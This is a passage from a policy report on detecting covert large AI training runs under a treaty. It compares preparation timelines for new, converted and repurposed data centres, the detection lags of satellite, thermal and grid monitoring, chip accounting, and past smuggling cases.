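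Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state may be able to power 100,000 H100s covertly without using the grid. Putting such a reactor on land would probably take years, however, and monitors would regain most of the time they had lost because the state converted an existing building.

Converting existing buildings can be slow. Epoch AI describes the later work at Zhangbei as upgrading buildings with new chillers, which suggests that at least some of them were already standing, and the first ones still took 17 months. Alibaba may not have been in a hurry. For a determined state, three to eight months is a reasonable range, but the lower end applies only to a building that already has the power it needs.

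### An existing data centre switched to secret work

If the state already has a working cluster, it can skip every step in the Abilene table. The chips, power, cooling and staff are in place, so it only has to load the data and code, move other users off the machines, and test.

Colossus 1 is again the best public evidence. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take over the site's entire computing capacity, more than 220,000 chips, within the month. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using it by 1 June. A satellite image from 15 June showed no major change at the site since February, apart from some solar panels. An analyst with only satellite images would not have known that one of the largest clusters in the world had a new user.

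The Colossus 1 deal was a commercial agreement between two companies, and Anthropic announced it. A government that wanted to use a cluster belonging to one of its own firms could move faster and would not announce it. Outsiders are often unsure who is using a data centre. Epoch AI lists this as a limit of its method, since cloud providers and AI developers tend to keep their arrangements secret.

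A state could also take only part of a site. Abilene now holds about a million H100-equivalents, so a secret run on 50,000 would occupy 5 per cent of it. The argument that large clusters take too long to build in secret does not apply here, because the state has nothing to build.

### How the deadline moves

The worked example assumed a four-month run on 50,000 H100-equivalents and a five-month confirmation time. The table applies these assumptions to the three kinds of project. The last column gives the latest month, counted from the start of preparation, in which a first signal would still be in time.

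| Project | Preparation time (months) | Preparation plus run (months) | Latest month for the first signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site | 16 to 34 | 20 to 38 | 15 to 33 |
| Converted building | 3 to 8 | 7 to 12 | 2 to 7 |
| Switched data centre | 0 to 1 | 4 to 5 | the first day at best |

The 14 months of preparation in the worked example were slightly optimistic for the state, since no new site in the table of dated cases reached 50,000 H100-equivalents that quickly. If preparation had taken 16 months, as at Abilene, the monitors would still have made their finding a month too late. If it had taken 19 months, as at Ulanqab, they would have made it two months early. A few months' difference in the building schedule decides whether monitors are in time for a new site, but a lag of 16 months is far too long for a converted building or a switched data centre.

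If a state spent three months running experiments on the same chips before the training run, monitors would have until month two or three to notice that the data centre had been switched to the secret project. But the state could run some of those experiments openly as part of its ordinary research.

The table also assumes that preparation begins after the treaty does. Negotiations could take years, and during that time a state could secretly build a data centre without breaking any rule. If it finished before signing, it would enter the treaty with a hidden site and no preparation left to do. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the parties can track every new chip, they need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement takes effect. That search would have to find finished buildings, which are harder to spot from above than building sites, although monitors can check older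 satellite images for signs of construction.

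## What satellites and power monitoring can see, and how soon

Each stage of building a data centre changes how the site looks from above. The early stages are the easiest to photograph but the hardest to interpret, because a cleared field may become a warehouse, a housing estate or a data centre. The table lists the main signs alongside the timetable at Abilene, counted from the first clearing in June 2024.

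| Sign | Months after clearing began at Abilene | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land | 0 to 3 | Any building project |
| Walls and roof | 3 to 6 | A warehouse or factory |
| Cooling units and backup generators | 6 to 12 | A data centre that does no AI work |
| Gas turbines | Five of ten in place by month 15 | An ordinary power plant |
| Waste heat, spinning fans, water vapour | From month 15 | A cryptocurrency mine |

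The table omits Abilene's substation because it had been there since 2022. In the United States, a substation usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building, with only the cables visible.

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to show cleared land and large buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Epoch AI tells AI data centres apart from warehouses and factories by their combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. Images taken before the roof goes on can be especially useful because, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, the foundations may show how the rows of computer racks will run.

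Signs of operation are subtler. Blurred fans revealed the first working building at Horinger. Epoch AI saw water vapour above that building in March 2026, and in May used parked cars as one sign that a second building had opened.

The first two rows of the table do not apply to a state that converts an existing building, and perhaps no row applies to one that switches a working data centre to secret work.

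### Converting chips to megawatts

Power is what makes a large cluster visible, so the estimate needs a conversion from chips to megawatts:

power = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead

Each H100 needs 1.7 to 2 kilowatts of site power, based on Epoch AI's multipliers. The chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,250 with its share of the server. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 for networking and other computing equipment, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. It then multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for everyone else, to cover cooling and other losses at peak load. When it estimates the world's total, it instead multiplies chip power by 2.5, which gives 1.75 kilowatts per H100, within the same range.

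The table uses the 1.4 multiplier for the H100 and Huawei's chips. The Abilene column uses Epoch AI's estimate of 147 megawatts for a building with 127,000 H100-equivalents.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | H100 chips | Newer Nvidia chips, as at Abilene | Huawei chips, as at Horinger | Loads similar to the H100 column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 MW | 1.2 MW | 3 MW | 1,600 American homes; a hospital or large hotel |
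| 10,000 | 20 MW | 12 MW | 29 MW | 16,000 homes; a paper mill or large university campus |
| 100,000 | 200 MW | 116 MW | 290 MW | 160,000 homes; an aluminium smelter |

Epoch AI compares a site of just under 50 megawatts to Albany, New York, and one of more than 1,000 megawatts to San Diego. It says sites typically consume 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, so a meter at the largest cluster in the table would show an average of 120 to 160 megawatts.

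Household comparisons depend on how much power each home is assumed to use. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) equates a 700-watt chip with an average American home, while the table assumes about 1.25 kilowatts per home. Published megawatt figures also differ in what they include. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half the figure above, because they count little more than the servers.

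AI hardware also becomes about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so a state that can get the new chips needs about half as much electricity for the same computing capacity after two years.

### How Epoch AI finds a data centre and measures it

Epoch AI's map of AI data centres is the best public example of what outsiders can do with commercial satellite images. Epoch's researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, news story, database or social media post, and then look for it in the images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

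Once analysts have the location, they use older satellite images to date when the land was cleared, when the roofs went on and when each building was completed. They also search for permits. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the number and size of the generators and sometimes a site plan.

The researchers next estimate power by counting the cooling units, measuring the fans and applying a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which implies about 212 megawatts. Cooling capacity lies between the power of the computers and the power of the whole site, so if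 the site uses 1.2 times as much power as its computers, the computers would draw between 175 and 210 megawatts.

Epoch AI warns that actual cooling capacity can be up to twice or as little as half the model's figure. It found smaller differences when it checked the model against other estimates of a site's power. The model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of those estimates, and Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. However, it tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so errors at an unfamiliar site could be larger. The model also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size.

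The type of chip adds more uncertainty than the cooling. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing capacity, the seven towers in Omaha could serve up to about 260,000 H100-equivalents. At the ratio for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, which uses a slower chip, the towers could serve as few as 33,000, and a run of a given size would take about eight times as long. Monitors who find an unknown building therefore need to know which chips the state could have obtained before they can estimate how long a run there would take.

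The map's coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimated that it included 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025 and 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent for the later estimate. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave an estimate of 44 per cent across 86 sites, and there are now 96. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly quoted the November 2025 estimate, but TechSpot took the 15 per cent to be the share that remained hidden, which would mean that Epoch AI had found 85 per cent.

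The 46 per cent figure is not the chance of finding a secret site. That chance could be higher, because much of the remaining capacity is in data centres that Epoch AI has not yet studied, or that are too small or too old for its map, and their owners may not be hiding them. It could also be lower, because Epoch AI learned of most of the sites on its map after somebody had talked about them, and a state running a secret project would try to prevent that.

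### From the photograph to the finding

Detecting a change on the ground involves three delays: the wait for a satellite to pass, the wait for someone to look at the picture, and the time it takes to recognise the site as an AI cluster.

The Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and customers can order commercial satellite images of a chosen place. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite passes frequent enough that buyers can always get a picture, although persistent cloud is a serious obstacle in some regions. A delay of days or a few weeks hardly matters for a project that takes a year or more.

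Months can pass before anyone looks at a site. Epoch AI's dated record for Horinger has no entries between June 2025 and March 2026. When Epoch updated its entry for Zhangbei in July 2026, its latest image of the site was from December 2025. Cost is part of the reason. The Federation gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing all of China once would cost around $144 million even at the lowest price. A small research group can afford to photograph only places it already suspects. An intelligence agency with its own satellites does not have this limit. Wasil and colleagues expect machine learning to speed up the sorting of images.

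Recognising a site as a data centre causes the longest delay, because more pictures don't help until the site has something distinctive to photograph. An image of Khazna's data centre site at Ajman from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, some vehicles and a few storage units near a power station. The Federation's analyst could interpret the image because Khazna had announced the project on 15 October. Builders were still working on the roof in November 2025, 18 months after the image was taken, so anyone who needed to see cooling equipment to identify the site would have waited at least that long.

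Researchers disagree about whether analysts could recognise a site without a tip. According to the Federation's study, they may not be able to reliably find even a very large data centre this way, because the buildings can be too generic. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic. They cite Joshua Clymer's image classifier, a program that labels buildings as data centres or not, which correctly identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. The two views are partly compatible, because Clymer's result shows how well software recognises a data centre in a picture it is given, while searching a whole country also depends on how many factories and hospitals it flags by mistake. Analysts have to check each one.

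Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centres from other kinds. Epoch AI has had some success using cooling capacity to do this. At Horinger, it treats two of the three zones as AI sites because they have far more cooling than ordinary servers need, and it leaves out the third. A cryptocurrency mine would probably also count as an AI site by this measure.

If states agreed to declare their data centres, this delay would be considerably shorter. Monitors could question a state about any large data centre missing from its list without first proving from satellite images that the building is used for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images this way, to check states' reports about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Baker and colleagues likewise expect images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect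 sites.

If a state followed Abilene's timetable, cooling equipment would appear between months 6 and 12. If it then took a month for a satellite to pass over and someone to examine the image, and one to three more months to recognize the site, the first signal would come between months 8 and 16. Given the confirmation time assumed earlier, monitors need that signal by month 15 at the latest. Imagery alone would therefore probably reveal a new site in time, but only narrowly. A training run in a converted building could finish before month 12.

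### The gas turbines at Memphis and Southaven

The gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis provide the best-dated evidence of how quickly outsiders notice power equipment. xAI announced the project on 5 June 2024 and began installing the turbines shortly afterwards, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The law center campaigned against the turbines, but other sources agree with its account of the main events.

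Residents noticed the turbines within two months. On 1 August, after hearing from them, the centre asked the county for any permits and learned that there were none. Later that month it estimated that the site had 18 turbines, Data Center Dynamics reported. An accurate count took until the spring of 2025, about ten months after the first turbines arrived, when a photographer in a small aircraft counted 35. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of them were running. On 24 April the centre obtained thermal images taken from an aeroplane with a handheld camera, and Oil & Gas Watch reported that at least 33 turbines were running at full heat.

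By the centre's dates, none of the 35 turbines had a permit when the aircraft flew over, because xAI applied for permits for 15 of them in January 2025 and the county approved the application on 2 July. The Federation of American Scientists, however, says the site had permits for 15 turbines at the time of the flight.

None of the key evidence in Memphis came from a satellite, though the Federation thinks satellite images could also have been used to count the turbines. A later study based on NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that gas turbines emit, rose by 3 per cent after xAI arrived. The press reported the finding in August 2025, more than a year after the first turbines. A rise that small could support suspicion of a known site, but it would hardly have led anyone to an unknown one.

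xAI repeated the pattern at Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines power its second data centre. Earthjustice, another legal group involved in the case, dates the first installation to 1 August 2025. The first public sign that unpermitted turbines were running came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise. In late January 2026 a reporter flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site, and Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* showed 15 unpermitted turbines in operation. The lag was about three months to the first complaint and nearly six to the thermal proof.

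These lags are probably shorter than monitors could expect for a secret project. xAI was building openly in Memphis, where residents could complain, campaigners could request public records, and nobody stopped aircraft from flying over the site. A state hiding a site would be more likely to close the airspace around it, but it would still struggle to hide dozens of turbines from the people living next to them.

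### AI data centres in western China

The discovery of data centres in Xinjiang in July 2025 is a harder test of detection, since the chips they were meant to hold were under American export controls. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg's reporters worked from investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, then confirmed a construction site in Yiwu County, on the edge of the Gobi Desert. The documents described plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reported 39 planned data centres, with about 70 per cent of the capacity at one state-owned site in Yiwu.

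Local governments had approved the projects in the last quarter of 2024, six to nine months before the public found out. Reporters found the site through paperwork and confirmed it by seeing it. Officials had published that paperwork, which they would not do for a project they meant to hide. It remained uncertain whether the chips would arrive, and a picture of a building site could not show that.

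China's state news agency publicises the large sites in Inner Mongolia, which makes them easier to find than a secret site would be. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) carries one of the agency's drone photographs of the VNET site at Ulanqab, and work at Horinger began with an official ceremony. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public sources to estimate that the Horinger site has less than a tenth of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Their work shows that outsiders can measure a Chinese site without the owner's help, but not that they could have found one China was hiding.

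### Heat seen from orbit

Until recently, thermal images sharp enough to pick out one piece of equipment came mostly from aircraft and drones. In December 2025, SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images from space, released an image of a bitcoin-mining data centre at Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). The image shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. SatVu launched a new satellite with the same resolution, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026.

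SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images often show a data centre starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. SatVu has a commercial interest in the claim, but drone evidence makes it plausible. On 21 January 2026 SynMax, which sells drone surveys, found a 52-megawatt unit already running in Red Oak, Texas. An industry database still listed the unit as under construction, with a start date of 28 February.

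Heat shows that a site is active more reliably than it shows what the site is doing. The Rockdale cryptocurrency mine draws 700 megawatts, as much as a very large AI site, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, and an analyst could not tell from the heat alone which of the two it was. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because the chips never stop, but a cryptocurrency mine also runs day and night.

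Thermal imaging also provides late warning, because a hidden site gives off little heat until its chips start working. That may be the day the training run begins, and a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents could be over within a month. If the state has switched a working data centre to secret work, the building was already hot, so its heat may not reveal the change. Thermal images are therefore most useful for confirming that a suspected site has started operating.

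### What the grid records show

Electricity companies know how much power each large customer uses, and grid operators see the load at substations. Most shops and offices use much more power by day than by night, whereas a data centre's load is high and nearly flat. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges, smelters and chemical plants also have flat loads. A flat load of 10 megawatts would stand out in an electricity company's records but would not show that the customer was running a data centre.

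Training has a more specific signature. The chips in a cluster work in step, so their power use falls almost together when they pause to exchange results or save a copy of the model. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. If 100,000 H100s dropped to half their rated power at once, the load would fall by 35 megawatts within moments and then jump back. Bitcoin miners have no reason to pause together, so this pattern could distinguish training from mining, which heat and average load cannot do. Monitors would need readings at least every second to see it, so monthly bills would not be enough. Batteries or an on-site power plant would smooth the pattern or keep it off the public grid.

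An outside state would find these records hard to get. In an open country, some of the information is public. For example, in July 2024 Memphis's electricity company published the capacity of the substations near xAI's site. Elsewhere, the state would need the electricity company's cooperation, or would have to get the data by espionage or with its own devices for measuring the grid, as Wasil and colleagues suggest.

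National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a single training cluster, although economists have used China's to check whether its reported growth was exaggerated. A 200-megawatt cluster uses at most 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours a year, less than 0.02 per cent of China's consumption.

The proposed treaty's drafters argue that states would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. If they are right, grid records would add little to an estimate for present conditions but a good deal to one for a future agreement. Under an agreement, inspectors could ask about every unexplained flat load above a set size. Satellites can detect the power lines that serve such loads even if states don't share their data.

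### The size below which these methods fail

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can identify sites above about 10 megawatts by their cooling equipment, if nobody is trying to hide them. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers that are common only on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

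A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. There are also many more small data centres to check. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

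The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin and comes mainly from Clymer's classifier. The classifier missed four data centres, all between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may detect smaller sites than a program built on public images can, while deliberate concealment would raise the limit.

How much this limit matters for a treaty depends on the treaty's threshold. By the conversion above, 10 megawatts supplies about 5,000 H100s, or about 8,600 H100-equivalents of the newer chips at Abilene. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a site of that size 11 to 19 months, longer than any run in Epoch AI's records. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take one to two months, and 10^24 less than a week. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals for an agreement that set a strict limit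 on training. Two set it at 10^27 FLOP, which a site too small for satellites to recognise could not reach in a reasonable time. The others set it at 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, and such a site could break either limit within two months.

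## Following the chips, and how long past diversions went unnoticed

A site too small for satellites to recognise still needs thousands of AI chips, and very few companies supply them. Nvidia, AMD, Google and a handful of others design nearly all the AI chips used outside China. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and three firms supply almost all the high-speed memory they use. Anyone who could read these companies' order books would know how many chips existed before any were delivered.

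The size of a chip order can suggest that the buyers will break the rules. In 2025 three Chinese technology companies ordered about 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which US rules let them buy but not use in large supercomputers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculated that to obey the rule, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each. Without inspecting any sites, it concluded that they would probably break the rule.

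Most countries that wanted to train a large model in secret would need this supply chain. Even in China, which makes its own AI chips, developers have preferred American ones. Only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025).

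### Chips made minus chips located

Monitors can treat the world's chips as an account:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips located

Chips that owners have scrapped or returned must count as "located", provided someone kept a record. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, and call the result "material unaccounted for".

The result is never exactly zero, because both counts contain errors. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is

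σ = √(σ_made² + σ_located²)

where σ_made and σ_located are the typical errors (standard deviations) in the two counts. Suppose monitors accept a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and want a 95 per cent chance of noticing a real diversion. The smallest diversion they can count on noticing is then about 3.3σ. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Chips in the account | Error in chips made | Error in chips located | σ | Smallest diversion that would show |
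|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 2% | 224,000 | 740,000 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | 14,000 | 47,000 |
| 500,000 (one country) | 1% | 2% | 11,000 | 37,000 |

In the first row, a state could take fourteen times the 50,000 chips in the worked example before monitors could be confident of noticing. Monitors could fix this by making both counts ten to twenty times more accurate, or by keeping a separate account for each country or large buyer. Separate accounts are cheaper but work less well against a state that takes a few chips from each of many accounts.

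Serial numbers let monitors pick chips at random and ask to see them, instead of counting every chip. If 50,000 out of 10 million are missing, a random sample of 600 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This only works if honest owners can produce every chip. If 1 per cent of chips are normally untraceable because of breakage and bad paperwork, the diversion raises the share to 1.5 per cent, and monitors need a sample of about 5,300 to tell the two rates apart. They would also have to know the normal rate beforehand.

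The real accounts are much worse than these examples. Even Epoch AI's map of data centres covers only about half of the world's AI computing capacity. Grunewald and Fist report that US chip companies often don't know where their products end up. American law makes an export violation a crime only if it is wilful, which gives companies a reason not to look too closely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in 2024. The law also limits what it can investigate inside China.

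### How long known diversions lasted

In the largest known diversion, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies from TSMC, which the United States had barred from supplying the Chinese company since 2020. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and IFP estimates that Huawei's stock could supply around a million of its Ascend 910C chips. Each chip runs finished models at about 60 per cent of an H100's speed, so a million would be roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, or twelve times the cluster in the worked example.

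TSMC knew how many dies it had made and where it had sent them, but the customer was a front. Anyone tracking chips by the buyer's name would count these as located. The diversion came to light in October 2024, after the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei product and found a TSMC die inside. In November the US government ordered TSMC to stop sending certain advanced chips to Chinese customers, and by 2025 it was considering a $1 billion fine. The date of the first delivery is not public, but making two million dies takes many months, so the diversion probably went unnoticed for more than a year.

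The table sets this case beside smaller ones. For the American prosecutions, the first diversion is the earliest that prosecutors allege.

| Case | Size | First known diversion | First discovery | First official action | Detection lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's dies from TSMC | More than 2 million dies | No public date | October 2024 | November 2024 | Probably more than 12 |
| Two exporters charged in California | More than 20 shipments | October 2022 | No public date | August 2025 | Up to 34 |
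| Servers sent to Russia through an Indian company | Nearly 9,000 chips | April 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024 | 6 |
| Four people charged in Florida | 400 A100s | October 2024 | No public date | November 2025 | Up to 13 |
| Texas company that pleaded guilty | $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | October 2024 | No public date | October 2025 | Up to 12 |
| Three people charged over American servers | $2.5 billion | 2024 | No public date | March 2026 | Up to 15 to 26 |
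| Purchases by Chinese universities and institutes | At least 56 chips | July 2025 | Mid-2026 | None known | About 12 |

Investigators seldom publish the date of their first suspicion, so the prosecutions give only an upper limit on how long each diversion went unnoticed. In the Florida case, agents stopped the third and fourth shipments, which means they had recognised the scheme some time before the charges.

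The six-month lag in the Russian case is the shortest. Bloomberg reporters found the servers in trade records, which were available because the goods crossed a border openly. A government smuggling chips for its own secret project could stop its customs office from publishing such records.

The last row comes from *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a review by the American non-profit C4ADS of Chinese procurement contracts signed between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The restricted chips were often buried in large multi-product orders, and regional resellers handled many of the sales. C4ADS published its findings no earlier than late June 2026, so even the most recent contracts had gone unreported for at least five months. The purchases were tiny (one institute bought four A100s), and the contracts show when the buyers signed, not when the chips entered China.

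The $2.5 billion case is the most worrying for a treaty. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, reported the charges, citing NBC News. One smuggler described by Grunewald and Fist handled 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each including servers. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 H100s, enough for the whole cluster in the worked example. Newer chips cost more but are more powerful, so the total computing capacity may have been similar. The charges are still allegations, and they don't show that the machines ended up in one place.

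### Why the true lags are longer

The table includes only diversions that somebody found, which can make the average lag look much shorter than it is. Suppose smugglers start new diversions at a steady pace for three years, monitors have a constant chance of finding each one every month, and discovery takes 36 months on average. At the end of the three years, monitors will have found only 37 per cent of the diversions. The average lag for those will be about ten months, less than a third of the true average.

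This invented case produces an average close to the lags in the table, so the true average could be three years. It could also be much shorter, because the dates of the charges overstate how long investigators took to notice. An analyst who knew the number of undiscovered diversions could correct for the missing cases, but estimates of that number vary by more than a factor of ten.

Even taken at face value, every recorded lag except the Russian one is too long for a converted building, where monitors need their first signal by somewhere between month 2 and month 7. The Russian case was fast enough only if the conversion was slow. A lag of 12 months would be early enough for a new site, where monitors have at least until month 15.

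Monitors would have more time if the state bought its chips well before it started on the building. But monitors who discover a diversion may learn only that chips are missing, and would still have to find them. That search would take up some of the five months assumed for confirmation, and might take longer.

Commercial smugglers are also an imperfect stand-in for a government. They advertise, and they get caught partly because they deal with many strangers. A state buying for one project would need fewer customers but more chips, and foreign intelligence services would presumably be more interested in it than in a reseller.

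### Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled

Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Theirs remains the most detailed public estimate for that year. In 2023 they had forecast only an even chance that the total would exceed 12,500.

The estimate comes from a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases while allowing for doubts about the reports. It rests mainly on press investigations by several outlets and on the authors' search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips in server listings and 400 in listings for separate cards. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although the authors call these data patchy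 and probably unreliable. A seller may advertise chips it doesn't have, and several sellers may advertise the same ones.

In one passage, the paper concludes that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but its model's range starts at 10,000. The model's wider range is safer to use, though its low end would be hard to believe if prosecutors prove the $2.5 billion case.

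No newer total has replaced it. In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the diversion of AI chips to China indisputable but its exact volume unknown. The 56 chips that C4ADS found are a minimum for one narrow channel and are almost no help in estimating the total.

At the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips a year, gathering a cluster of 50,000 would take a little over four months of the entire trade. A state that captured a third of the trade would need about 13 months. Grunewald and Fist found that an individual order in 2024 arrived within weeks, so the limit is the number of orders. The cluster would take 21 orders of 2,400 chips, each with its own brokers and shipments, and somebody could notice any one of them.

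### Nvidia's new requirement and the Senate hearing

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets a customer prove in a BIS audit which chips it has and where they are. It uses data from the servers and the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also keep inspecting chips at customers' sites after delivery.

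Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia had already made joining the programme a condition of official partner status for cloud providers, so the requirement extends an existing one. It improves the account's "located" count for buyers in the regions where chips have tended to disappear, and it could reveal a missing batch at the next check instead of a year or more later. It covers just over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than half the number at the Colossus 1 site in Memphis.

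Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. Journalists had been reporting small-scale smuggling since 2023, so Nvidia, which has the best records, took about three years to concede publicly what the press had found. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). His explanation is self-serving, but it also fairly describes why the second term of the account is so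 uncertain.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks would go further, because the evidence would come from the chip itself. In the version that CSET prefers, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres from the server. Slow networks can delay replies, so a late reply proves little, but a quick one is good evidence that the chip is in the right region. The method can show which country a chip is in, but not which building. IFP says it needs no new hardware.

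CSET concludes that such a system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, is the most robust method available and that its cost is feasible. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends, among other things, that a single body keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands. Otherwise, a chip that belonged in Singapore could pass a location check in Malaysia without anyone knowing it was in the wrong country.

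The effect on the lag would depend on how often the chips report. If each chip had to report once a month, a diverted chip would miss its next report two weeks after diversion, on average. Monitors would then need time to rule out a broken server or a lost connection, perhaps a month or two for a large batch. With annual inspections, a diverted chip would go unnoticed for six months on average, and a cheat who knew the inspection date could return the chips for the day.

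Congress has not yet made any of this compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes the text that a House committee approved in March 2026. Under that text, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to impose the requirement, twice as long as in the original bill, and could choose periodic audits instead of location signals. More advanced mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it. That register might be the most useful part of the bill for a future treaty, because it would supply the "located" side of the account.

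Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Three companies that develop location technology, and would profit from the bill, have urged Congress to pass it.

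The bill is one of three on chip exports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 5 December Congress has not passed the package. If the chip bill became law this month in its March form, location checks or audits would start by December 2027.

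Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. A ban would make the evidence easier to interpret, though it would create no new record of where chips are. While some sales are legal, an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre may have been sold under a licence. Under a full ban on a chip type, finding any recent chip of that type would itself be a warning sign.

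### Chips that the new measures would miss

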